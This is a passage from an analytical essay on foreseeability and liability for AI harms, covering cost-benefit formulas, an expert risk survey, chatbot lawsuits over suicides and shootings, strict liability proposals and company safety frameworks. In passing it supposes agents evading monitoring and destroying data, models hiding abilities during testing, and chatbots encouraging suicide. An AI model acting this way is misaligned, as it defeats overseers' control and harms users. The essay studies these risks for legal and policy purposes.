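A judge who followed *Edwards* might well require the safeguard in every row of the table. In the top and bottom rows, the safeguard costs $20 million and prevents an expected loss of $10 million. The cost is twice the expected loss, but that is hardly a gross disproportion.

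Goudie (2020), in *Liability for Accident in Public Park*, reports a High Court ruling that a London council did not have to warn people on a park path about a cricket match being played with a hard ball. The court had to consider how serious an accident might be, how likely it was and what the council could have done about it.

Some American judges count severity in deciding whether an agency must consider a harm at all. *Thinking About the "Practically Unthinkable"*, a Federalist Society Review article on energy projects, quotes a ruling that an environmental effect is foreseeable if a prudent person would take it into account in reaching a decision. A prudent person approving an oil port would consider a 1-in-5,000 chance of a ruined coast but ignore the same chance of a damaged fence. The article also quotes a public health ruling that danger includes both "a lesser risk of a greater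 harm" and a greater risk of a lesser one.

### Limits with numbers

Judges can describe likelihood in words, but engineers need figures. The American aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours is the same for an airliner with 70 seats as for one with 500. Britain's nuclear limits on the risk of death also do not change, whatever an operator says about the cost of meeting them. Regulators allow less serious failures to happen more often, but within a category of severity they do not set a stricter limit for a worse accident.

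These figures are acceptance criteria, and applying them still requires looking for possible failures. An aircraft manufacturer has to identify and analyse a failure before it can show that the failure is rare enough. British nuclear designers may also keep reducing risk after they have met a numerical target. EDF Energy's *Safety Requirements and PSA Objectives*, which concerns the design of a British reactor, combines such targets with the aim of making the risk of a radioactive release "as low as is reasonably practicable". The United States' exemption for Class 9 accidents was a more dangerous kind of cut-off, because it let applicants skip the analysis that might have shown the exemption to be wrong.

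A numerical limit is predictable, an inspector can check the calculation, and a company can't avoid it by exaggerating its costs. But without the failure records that aviation engineers have, a limit of 1 in 10,000 for AI would look precise but be based on a guess.

### One risk or a hundred

Even with perfect estimates, whether a risk exceeds a probability cut-off depends on how finely a company divides its risks. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic theft by AI-assisted codebreaking is 1 in 500, and the company lists any risk above 1 in 10,000. As a single entry, the theft has a probability 20 times the cut-off.

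Suppose an analyst divides the theft into ten kinds of attacker and ten kinds of target, making 100 separate paths to the same harm. If the paths are equally likely, each has a yearly chance of 1 in 50,000, one-fifth of the threshold. The analyst removes all 100, and the theft disappears from the list even though it is as likely as before.

This could happen without any dishonesty. A careful analyst is supposed to write detailed scenarios, and each added detail makes a scenario less probable. An unscrupulous company could do it on purpose, and a critic could cheat in the other direction by merging unrelated harms into "any disaster involving AI" until their combined probability passed the threshold. A numerical threshold therefore doesn't settle the argument over how generally to describe a harm.

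Aviation regulators dealt with this problem when they chose their limit. They started with a target of one catastrophic system failure per ten million flight-hours for the whole aircraft, assumed there were about 100 ways such a failure could happen, and divided by 100 to get the limit for each. An AI regulator could likewise set a cut-off for a whole category of harm, then require developers to add up the probabilities of every path to that harm before excluding any path.

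The Hand formula also requires adding up the risk from every path. If the theft would cost $100 billion, the expected loss is $200 million a year across all paths but only $2 million for each path, too little to justify a $20 million safeguard.

### What 272 experts thought

Probability estimates for harms without precedent usually come from asking people. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions.

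The researchers took their 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which draws on 74 earlier frameworks. The risks range from discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy to cyberattacks, unemployment, environmental damage and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Experts estimated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of people rating each risk varied from 34 to 163.

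For every risk, the expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the five years to September 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, a financial loss of at least $100 billion, or comparable harm that is harder to count, such as the global collapse of democracy. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. A $1 billion loss, which is enough to meet California's definition of a catastrophe, is only "severe" on this scale.

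The experts did this for two futures. In "business as usual", companies and governments carry on as they are and add no measures specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible and cost-effective efforts. The averages for some of the risks that experts thought most dangerous were:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
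| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals in conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks averaged at least 10%. With new measures, five did: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

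The experts disagreed more than the averages show. Saeri and colleagues give a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities, but that interval measures the precision of the panel's average, not the spread of the experts' answers. An average of 21.5% could arise if everyone gave roughly that figure, or if a fifth of the panel were almost certain of catastrophe and the rest saw hardly any chance. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts "diverge sharply" on how much probability to give the top level. The experts disagreed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and concentration of power than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the whole list, only 26.8% picked weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice.

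### What the estimates can establish

If the panel is roughly right, the argument about cut-offs hardly matters for these risks. A 5% chance over five years is about 1% a year, a hundred times a cut-off of 1 in 10,000. A $100 billion loss at 1% a year is the middle row of the Hand table, where the safeguard passes easily.

But there are good reasons to doubt the figures. The panel's members study AI risk and are not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, although for a far worse catastrophe, with about 800 million deaths.

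The definition of "catastrophic" is a bigger problem. The averages do not separate a $100 billion loss, which is a bad year for a large industry, from a million deaths, which would be among the worst disasters in modern history. An expert who gives environmental harm a 12% chance of catastrophe may be thinking of an expensive strain on power grids or of a ruined continent. The researchers acknowledge that their categories of harm may not be equivalent, and they describe their results as a summary of expert beliefs, not real-world frequencies.

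Expert opinion is still relevant to foreseeability. Lord Reid asked whether a risk would occur to a careful person in the defendant's position and whether that person would dismiss it. A developer who claims that no sensible person would have worried about AI-enabled cyberattacks now has to explain why a panel of specialists put the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks at about one in five. That estimate is strong evidence even if the true chance is a hundred times lower, because a careful engineer would not dismiss a 1-in-500 chance of a million deaths.

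The study is weaker evidence about any particular harm. Its category of weapons and cyberattacks covers everything from a government's autonomous weapons to a lone criminal with an ordinary chatbot, so the 21% figure is not an estimate of the chance of theft by codebreaking. The experts were also given the list of risks, so their answers don't show whether a careful developer would have thought of each one unprompted. A percentage alone is not the credible scientific evidence that the 1986 environmental rule required, though the experts' written reasons might point to some.

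The study can't show what a developer should do, either. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost, and they described "pragmatic mitigations" so briefly that different experts may have imagined different policies. Applying the Hand formula requires an estimate of how much a particular safeguard reduces the risk, which can't be worked out from a fall from 21% to 12% under an unspecified set of policies.

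### Tiny chances of enormous losses

If the test for requiring a safeguard multiplies probability by loss, someone can make the safeguard mandatory by imagining a large enough catastrophe. Suppose someone claims that the next update to the household agent has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everybody on Earth. At $10 million a life, the loss is about $80,000 trillion, so the expected loss is $80 million and the formula requires the $20 million safeguard. Nobody can show that the chance is one in a billion rather than one in a trillion, which would reduce the expected loss to $80,000. If a critic does argue the probability down, the person making the claim can raise the expected loss again by counting future generations.

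Richard Posner, a federal judge and a leading advocate of the economic analysis of law, wanted to apply cost-benefit analysis to catastrophes. *Thinking About the "Practically Unthinkable"* calls his method "elegant in theory" but finds that it gives regulators no real guidance without reliable evidence of the probability, the loss and the cost. Posner's partial answer was to divide the cost of the precaution by the loss and ask whether the true probability is likely to be above or below the result. For a $20 million safeguard against a $100 billion theft, the result is 1 in 5,000. An expert who cannot say whether the chance is 1 in 300 or 1 in 900 may still be confident that it is above 1 in 5,000.

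This works well for the theft but badly for the update. Dividing $20 million by $80,000 trillion gives 1 in 4 billion, and no one has any basis for saying whether the actual probability is higher or lower. Posner's method at least shows when an argument depends on a number that nobody could know.

Cass Sunstein, a law professor who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, worried more about people who skip the arithmetic. Vice President Dick Cheney, for instance, argued that the government should respond to a 1% chance of a catastrophic terrorist attack as if it were a certainty. In the top row of the Hand table, that would raise the expected loss from $10 million to $1 billion.

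Sunstein called a strong precautionary principle "paralyzing". Such a principle forbids any step that might cause serious harm until someone proves it safe, but doing nothing can also cause serious harm, so the principle forbids that too. A developer that withholds a codebreaking model keeps it from thieves, but also from bank engineers who would use it to find their weakest systems. For the household agent, someone could claim with equal authority that cancelling the update has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everybody. Sunstein still thought it could be reasonable to guard against the worst case when nobody can estimate the probabilities, as long as the precautions are not ruinously expensive and do not create comparable dangers.

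I think the best response to the problem of invented numbers is to apply Lord Reid's two steps in order. A more severe harm should deserve attention at a lower probability, but the standard for believing that it is a real possibility should not be lower. Nobody has given a reason to think the household update could kill everyone, so it fails the first step, and there is no need to multiply its probability by its severity. The codebreaking theft passes the first step because researchers have found the weaknesses, and its severity can then count in full.

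### Evidence that would change minds

Supporters of a cut-off have to trust very small probability estimates, and some of these have proved unreliable. *Thinking About the "Practically Unthinkable"* recounts that, before the 2011 meltdowns, a document on managing accidents at the Fukushima plant described a severe accident as "practically unthinkable". An estimate can be tiny because the danger is tiny or because the analysis is wrong. Suppose an analysis puts a risk at one in a million but has a 1% chance of being wrong, in which case the true risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 1 in 10,000.

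A good record of how often events occurred after experts rated their probability below some cut-off would therefore help settle whether to use one. If the events were as rare as predicted, a cut-off would be much safer than it looks now, but if they happened a hundred times as often, its supporters should give it up.

If small probabilities turn out to contain no information, people who want severity to count should change their minds about the numbers, though not necessarily the principle. This would be the case if the same expert said 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million depending on the question's wording. Saeri and colleagues could partly test their panel without waiting for a catastrophe, because their experts also gave probabilities for "substantial" and "severe" harms, which include financial losses between $1 million and $10 billion. By 2030, enough of these harms should have occurred to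 compare with the forecasts. If the panel greatly overestimated severe harms, it probably overestimated catastrophic ones too.

Evidence of near misses would help both sides. Lord Reid's mathematician could have calculated the risk to Bessie Stone because people had noticed the balls that went over the fence and hit nobody. A developer could likewise count how often users try to turn its models against payment systems, how many safeguards each attempt gets past, and how often an agent evades its monitoring. Several hundred attempts that all failed at the first safeguard would support a low estimate of the risk, whereas a few that reached the last one would make it very hard to call the theft far-fetched.

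## What a developer is expected to know, and whether the law rewards not looking

A developer that counts how often its agents evade monitoring learns how serious the risk is, but it also creates a record that a victim's lawyer can later show to a jury. A rival that never counts has no such record, and after an accident its engineers can truthfully say they didn't know how serious the risk was. Whether that helps the rival depends on whose knowledge a court considers, as of what date, and how much investigation it expects.

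### The knowledge of a careful expert

Actual knowledge is what people in the company knew. Constructive knowledge is what the law treats them as knowing because reasonable inquiry would have revealed it. Courts usually accept either. Ramakrishnan quotes *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug with "actual or constructive knowledge" that the drug is too harmful for anyone to use.

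American courts expect more of a manufacturer than of an ordinary person. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a man who had installed asbestos insulation for more than thirty years sued the companies that made it. None of them had tested the dust's effects on insulation workers, and they argued that they could not have foreseen the danger. The Fifth Circuit held that a manufacturer has the "knowledge and skill of an expert" and must keep up with the research and test its product.

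Under that standard, a court would compare an AI developer with a careful specialist in advanced models. It would expect the developer to have read the published research on getting around a model's refusals and to have run the tests that other laboratories run routinely. A dentist who uses the same model to book appointments would not have to know any of this, so the same harm can be foreseeable to the developer but not to its customer.

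What counts as foreseeable depends as much on the date as on the person. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), an English case, two patients were paralysed in 1947 because disinfectant had seeped into their anaesthetic through invisible cracks in the glass. Nobody published a warning about such cracks until 1951. Lord Denning said that the court "must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles", and the hospital won.

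Fathom, an AI policy group, doubts that jurors can do this for AI. It sympathises with the juror who must decide whether a company chose reasonable tests ten years earlier, in what was then a "very messy and very nascent field". It adds that companies may learn little from such a late verdict about what care requires by then. This is a fair criticism of lawsuits as a way to teach developers what to do, but it is less persuasive as a claim that jurors can't reconstruct the past. Dated research papers and rival companies' safety reports show fairly well what an expert could have known in a given month.

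### Europe's state-of-the-art defence

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. But the manufacturer has a defence if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time "was not such that the defectiveness could be discovered".

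The test is objective. It refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a developer cannot rely on its own engineers' ignorance. The relevant period continues for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, which suits a model that its developer keeps updating. Member states may remove the defence, within limits.

Under these rules, a company gains little by not looking for flaws. A developer that ran no tests would have to prove that the best available tests would have found nothing. If it refuses a court's order to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The defence works only when nobody had a method of finding the flaw, as might be true of a model that hides its abilities during testing. An industry could therefore benefit from neglecting a whole branch of testing, though a single company could not.

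The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses, so a bank that lost money to AI-assisted codebreaking would need another legal claim.

### What a written warning costs

Ramakrishnan argues that American liability law still gives developers a reason not to investigate. A company that studies a danger can offer the study as proof of care, but a victim may also use it to help prove that the model can cause the harm and that the company knew it. Proof of knowledge can bring punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation when a defendant consciously ignored a serious risk. Lawyers in toxic-chemical cases have seen this pattern for decades. Ramakrishnan finds it more troubling in AI because society depends on a few companies to discover dangers that hardly anyone else is equipped to study.

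The size of the problem depends on what a repair would cost. Suppose a flaw in an agent is expected to cause $10 million of harm, and a nearly free test would reveal it. If the company has no record of the flaw, victims win half the time, so the company expects to pay $5 million. If it has a record and doesn't repair the flaw, victims always win, so it expects to pay the full $10 million.

When the repair costs $1 million, the company should run the test, because finding and fixing the flaw is cheaper than paying $5 million. When the repair costs $8 million, a careful company would still make the repair, since it prevents $10 million of harm, but a selfish company would skip the test and save $3 million. In this example, the law rewards ignorance only when a repair is worthwhile but expensive. Repairs may well be expensive when the danger is new and nobody has practice fixing it.

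Constructive knowledge reduces the reward for not looking. If victims of the untested flaw won nine times in ten, the company would expect to pay $9 million and would do better to test and repair. But victims have to show what the missing test would have found, and usually that the developer would then have acted differently. Ramakrishnan notes that judges often relax these requirements. For instance, when a company has failed to warn about a danger, many courts presume that the customer would have heeded a warning.

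His own proposal, the malfunction doctrine, would do more to discourage developers from not looking for risks. If a model did something plainly unacceptable, such as encouraging a child's suicide, a jury could find the developer careless without any further evidence, so a company would gain much less from having no records of the risk.

Disclosure laws also limit the advantage of not looking for risks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and the EU's Code of Practice requires its signatories to search for systemic risks before release. Ramakrishnan's claim that no regulatory regime pushes AI companies to test is therefore too strong for Europe, though it is closer to the truth in the United States. SB 53 lets each company choose its methods and covers only catastrophes as the law defines them, so a developer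 could comply without ever studying whether its chatbot worsens delusions.

Whistleblower protection helps mainly when an employee already knows something. An employee can report that managers hid a test result, or cancelled a test because they feared what it would show, but has nothing to report if nobody thought of the test.

### Voluntary standards in court

A developer may also have to answer for skipping tests that no law requires. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, already carry legal weight in the United States because courts ask what practice was reasonable. A victim's lawyer could show jurors that the framework recommended a precaution and that the developer didn't take it.

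Following the rest of the industry is not a complete defence. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which Learned Hand, the judge who later devised a formula for weighing precautions, ruled against the owners of tugboats that lacked working radio receivers. The receivers could have picked up a storm warning. Most other tugs lacked them too, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that the storm destroyed. By the same reasoning, a laboratory could be held liable for not running a cheap and obvious test, even if none of its rivals had run it.

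Kierans and colleagues are more hopeful than Ramakrishnan about written records. They cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry which found that good documentation of how a company manages risk can reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. They contrast this with Japan before the Fukushima accident, where other researchers found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge even though procedures were formally correct. Both views can be right, because records help a company that acts on what it finds, and the nuclear companies in the study had inspectors and insurers who would notice missing records.

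Claimants are already using OpenAI's voluntary rules against it. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, sued over a plan that ChatGPT allegedly wrote for taking her off her medication. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the complaint relies on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models. Under the Model Spec, users cannot override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on medical advice has less authority. The parents argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build a firm safeguard and chose not to build one for medical advice. OpenAI replied that Wan had used a model it has since withdrawn.

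A company that publishes vaguer rules would give such lawyers less to quote. Repairs raise a similar problem in American law. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars a victim from using a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the company was careless before it, partly because companies might otherwise hesitate to improve anything. Legislators could protect safety tests in the same way, but victims would then lose some of their best evidence.

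### Allegations and rulings in the chatbot cases

The most useful American ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer, aged 14, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked. Her complaint alleged that Google had refused to release the founders' earlier chatbot in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and that Google employees had worried about people reading too much meaning into a machine's words.

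The defendants said they owed Sewell no duty of care. The judge rejected Garcia's argument that the company's control over its chatbots created a special relationship with Sewell. But under Florida law, a duty also arises when someone creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk" to others and is in a position to control it. The judge found the complaint "replete with allegations" that the defendants knew of the dangers, and let the negligence claim continue.

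At that stage a court assumes the complaint is true, so the ruling means that such knowledge, if proved, can support a duty of care. It does not establish that the defendants had the knowledge, that they were careless, or that the app caused the death. According to Ramakrishnan, the parties agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and four related ones, so no jury will decide those questions. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, had warned that early victories might give claimants "false hope", but he also thought such suits might eventually overwhelm the AI industry.

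Testing is a central issue in the cases against OpenAI. A San Francisco court is handling twelve of them together, many concerning suicides, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, brought one of them. Ramakrishnan reports their allegation that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to launch a day before Google. OpenAI answered that the model had passed thorough tests, including on users' mental health. Rushed testing will hurt OpenAI if a jury believes the family, and thorough testing will help it if the jury believes the company. Either result would give developers less reason to avoid testing for risks.

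A cynical lawyer could make a stronger case from lawsuits over two mass shootings. Several concern the April 2025 attack at Florida State University. In one, OpenAI told the court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The claimants amended their suits, and in November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended claims too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

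OpenAI can't make the same argument as easily about the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed eight people in February 2026. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the shooter's account for content about gun violence. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports the victims' allegation that the company's investigators judged her a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that others overruled them. OpenAI closed the account without telling the police, and she opened another. The company says it didn't know about the second account until after the shooting, and denies that public relations influenced its decision not to tell the police.

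British Columbia has sued as well. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*, the province alleges in its complaint that OpenAI's leaders thought the case fell short of their "higher threshold" for reporting, which required a credible and imminent threat. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police.

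Since *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), psychotherapists in California have had to take reasonable steps to protect a patient's intended victim if they realised, or by the standards of their profession should have realised, that the patient was dangerous. In November 2026 OpenAI argued that this duty should not apply to it because it is not a therapist, according to *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026).

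A chatbot company would be unwise to stop scanning for violence so that it could always say it had not known, though a cynical lawyer might draw that lesson from comparing the two shootings. Any chatbot company now knows that some users discuss planned attacks, and a jury could easily find that a careful company would look for those conversations. The Tumbler Ridge claimants also object to what OpenAI did with the warning, not to the scanning that produced it.

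Several states have sued under consumer-protection laws, including eight that filed suits in October accusing OpenAI of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that no court has established the allegations. Knowledge matters in such a case because an internal record of danger may show that the company's public reassurances were dishonest, whether or not a particular injury was foreseeable.

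### When executives predict disaster

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI company in San Francisco. They want a court to stop the companies from developing or deploying models more capable than their best current ones. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* says the suit relies on the companies' own warnings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, and Elon Musk has spoken of "civilization destruction". *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the complaint also cites a securities filing in which Anthropic said the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe.

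The nonprofits are suing under California's unfair competition law and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Unlike plaintiffs in an ordinary negligence case, they are not suing over a death or injury of their own. They describe past incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, and future dangers. Even if they win, the court might not decide whether any particular catastrophe was reasonably foreseeable.

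A negligence court could still use the warnings. After a catastrophe, a company whose chief executive had put the odds of a very bad outcome at 1 in 4 could hardly argue that the danger was far-fetched under Lord Reid's test. Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* reports that the province's attorney general has used a similar argument about Tumbler Ridge, noting that AI executives themselves have called for a slowdown.

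But a warning shows foresight only of the harm it describes. "Civilization destruction" is even broader than "injury by an AI agent", and it doesn't suggest a cut-off timer or any other precaution. Amodei's estimate concerns the future of AI in general, not the next release of Claude. A call for a slowdown is weak evidence that OpenAI should have foreseen one teenager's crime. The reported opinion that OpenAI's own reviewers had of her is far stronger evidence. A specific warning is more useful to a claimant. If a developer writes that its model can find flaws in widely used encryption, it will struggle to argue later that theft by codebreaking was unforeseeable.

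An executive's warning also doesn't prove the danger is real. The speaker might be wrong, or might want investors to think the product is powerful. A court that required credible scientific evidence, as the 1986 environmental rule did, would ask for the reasons behind the number. Foreseeability is only one part of a negligence claim.

If courts treated every public warning as an admission that the company knew of the risk, executives might stop giving warnings. Silence would protect them less than it seems, because everyone in the industry has heard Amodei's warnings and a court could charge his silent competitors with the same constructive knowledge. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must also disclose its serious risks to investors. Private test results are different, because competitors cannot learn from them, and if a company never runs a test, a court may never discover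 that it could have. The law's effect on testing is therefore a bigger worry than its effect on public warnings.

### Strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to apply strict liability to advanced AI, as they do to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, so that developers would pay for harm even if they were careful. He argues that in negligence cases courts look for a precaution the developer failed to take, and there may be none when a model does something that current science can neither predict nor prevent. He also argues that courts in these cases don't consider whether the developer should have built the model at all.

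Strict liability would largely remove the reward for ignorance. In the example of the faulty agent, the company would expect to pay $10 million whether or not it had a record of the flaw, so it would save money by running the test and fixing the flaw, even if the repair cost $8 million.

Ramakrishnan disagrees with Weil's account of negligence. He thinks a court can already find a developer negligent for releasing a model whose remaining danger is too great, and he cites Lord Reid's remark about cricket in *Bolton v Stone*. He also doubts that strict liability would make companies more open. Victims would still have to prove which model caused the harm, so companies would still have a reason to avoid creating that evidence. For instance, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can log what a hacker asked for, but one that publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work)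 has no such record. In a negligence case, a careless decision to publish could at least count against the developer.

He also objects that a company cannot pay more than it owns. He imagines a developer worth $5 billion whose model might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The last column below adds the cost of each safety programme to what the developer would expect to lose under strict liability.

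| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to the public | Developer's expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

The basic programme is best for the developer, although the comprehensive one is by far the best for everyone else. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law gives the developer a better incentive, because it pays no damages if it convinces a jury it was careful. This is partly right. If a jury would certainly accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer's total for that row falls to $50 million and the developer chooses it. But if only the comprehensive programme would satisfy a jury, the developer is still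 better off buying the basic one and risking bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan accepts that the problem remains severe under negligence.

Weil would collect some of the money early, through punitive damages for smaller accidents. Suppose an agent escapes its monitoring and destroys $10 million of data, and that such an escape had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, which nobody could have paid for. The expected loss from the disaster is $1 billion, so the developer would owe up to $1 billion on top of the $10 million. Weil would allow this only where the precautions that prevent the small accident would also reduce the danger of the large one. He would also require developers to carry insurance, so they would have to satisfy an insurer before training or release.

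This would make companies care about disasters after which no one could sue. But courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct and do not base them on disasters that never happened, so Weil expects the change to require legislation. A jury would also have to choose the probability, and choosing 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000 would reduce the extra sum to $10 million. The method works only if small accidents happen before the large one, and it could lead a company to suppress the small accidents without making the large one less likely.

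Ramakrishnan's broadest objection to strict liability is that developers do not receive all the benefits of their models. A codebreaking model sold at a modest price might help thousands of banks find their weak systems, but its developer could be liable for the full cost of a single theft. The developer might therefore withhold the model even if the public would be better off with it.

### The phrase returns

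Replacing negligence with strict liability does not always get rid of foreseeability. The American rule on abnormally dangerous activities, in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, requires a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm". The EU's defence depends on what an expert could have discovered.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, published model legislation titled *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*. It would make developers of the largest models strictly liable for any catastrophe that kills at least 100 people, seriously injures 500, does $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. It counts the harm from one event or over any 12 months, which avoids some of the arguments about what a "single incident" is under SB 53. A developer could not defend itself by saying that its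 model had acted unexpectedly. California already bars the defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously, but it still lets a developer present evidence about foreseeability.

For models with published weights, however, the institute's bill limits liability to "reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm" during the five years after release. The limit makes sense because strangers can alter such a model in ways that its developer neither controls nor hears about. But it also brings back the argument over what was foreseeable, in the cases where that will be hardest to settle. If a gang retrains a published model to break encryption, the developer will say that it foresaw misuse but not this kind, and its defense will be stronger if it never tested how easily someone could retrain the model.

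The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, the publication Transformer reported in December 2026. Under the draft as described, a victim might not have to prove that anyone foresaw the action. A theft directed by a criminal would be less clearly covered, because the model would be doing what its user wanted.

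Ramakrishnan prefers to penalise the failure to look. A legislature could order extra damages when a developer loses a lawsuit and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent experts to investigate that kind of risk. In the example of the faulty agent, adding a little over 60% to the damages would make the test worth running. But he doubts that any penalty after the event will be enough for the largest dangers, since a bankrupt company cannot pay it. He wants the law to require developers to investigate before anything goes wrong, and to give independent experts the power to check that they have.

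## How complete existing risk lists are

An outside expert can prove that a risk list is incomplete by naming a harm it should include but doesn't. Nobody can prove that a list is complete, because they would have to check it against a second list of everything that could go wrong, and then prove that the second list was complete too.

A risk list can be complete for a very small system. An engineer can list and check every position of a two-bolt lock, for example. But a general-purpose model accepts any text, and an agent built on it may be able to use almost any website, so no one can list everything it might do. A list with the single entry "harm caused by AI" would also be complete, but it would be too broad to help a tester decide what to check.

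Researchers therefore compare lists with one another, or with harms that happened later. They can also check whether the company that keeps a list has any way to add to it.

### Twelve company frameworks

The most detailed study of company lists is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a group that rates how AI companies manage risk. They examined the frameworks that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They drew up 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, then scored each company from 0 to 100% on each criterion. A zero means that the framework doesn't mention the practice. Two researchers divided the first round of scoring between them, and two others checked the results for consistency.

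Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards cannot fully explain the low scores.

One criterion bears directly on completeness because it measures whether a company commits to looking for unidentified kinds of risk, for example by letting testers probe a model without a particular danger in mind. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero, and the other three scored at most 10%. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 suggested that adversarial testing might turn up new risks, and Nvidia said it might test for "emerging risks", but none described a process for finding such risks. OpenAI's first framework did better than its current one, calling its own list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and setting up a dedicated effort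 to add new categories.

The zeros overstate the problem somewhat, because the study separately scored how companies search for new risks after release. Meta and Cohere each got 50% there, and Meta got 75% for its plans to bring new risks into its assessments. According to a late-2025 comparison of frameworks by the Future of Life Institute, Meta earned these scores because it holds workshops where experts try to think of new catastrophes, and it designs new tests if they succeed. Google DeepMind promised to "continue to assess whether there are other risk domains" with severe risks, but gave no method. Even so, nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for having a process to find new kinds of risk after release.

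Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do. Anthropic described open-ended testing in a 2022 research paper but got no credit for it because its framework did not mention it. xAI, by contrast, promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. Companies also got credit for having a process, regardless of its quality.

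SaferAI also has a stake in the results. The study takes its criteria from a risk-management proposal led by Siméon Campos, one of the study's own authors, and SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The researchers disclose their work for G42 and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check them.

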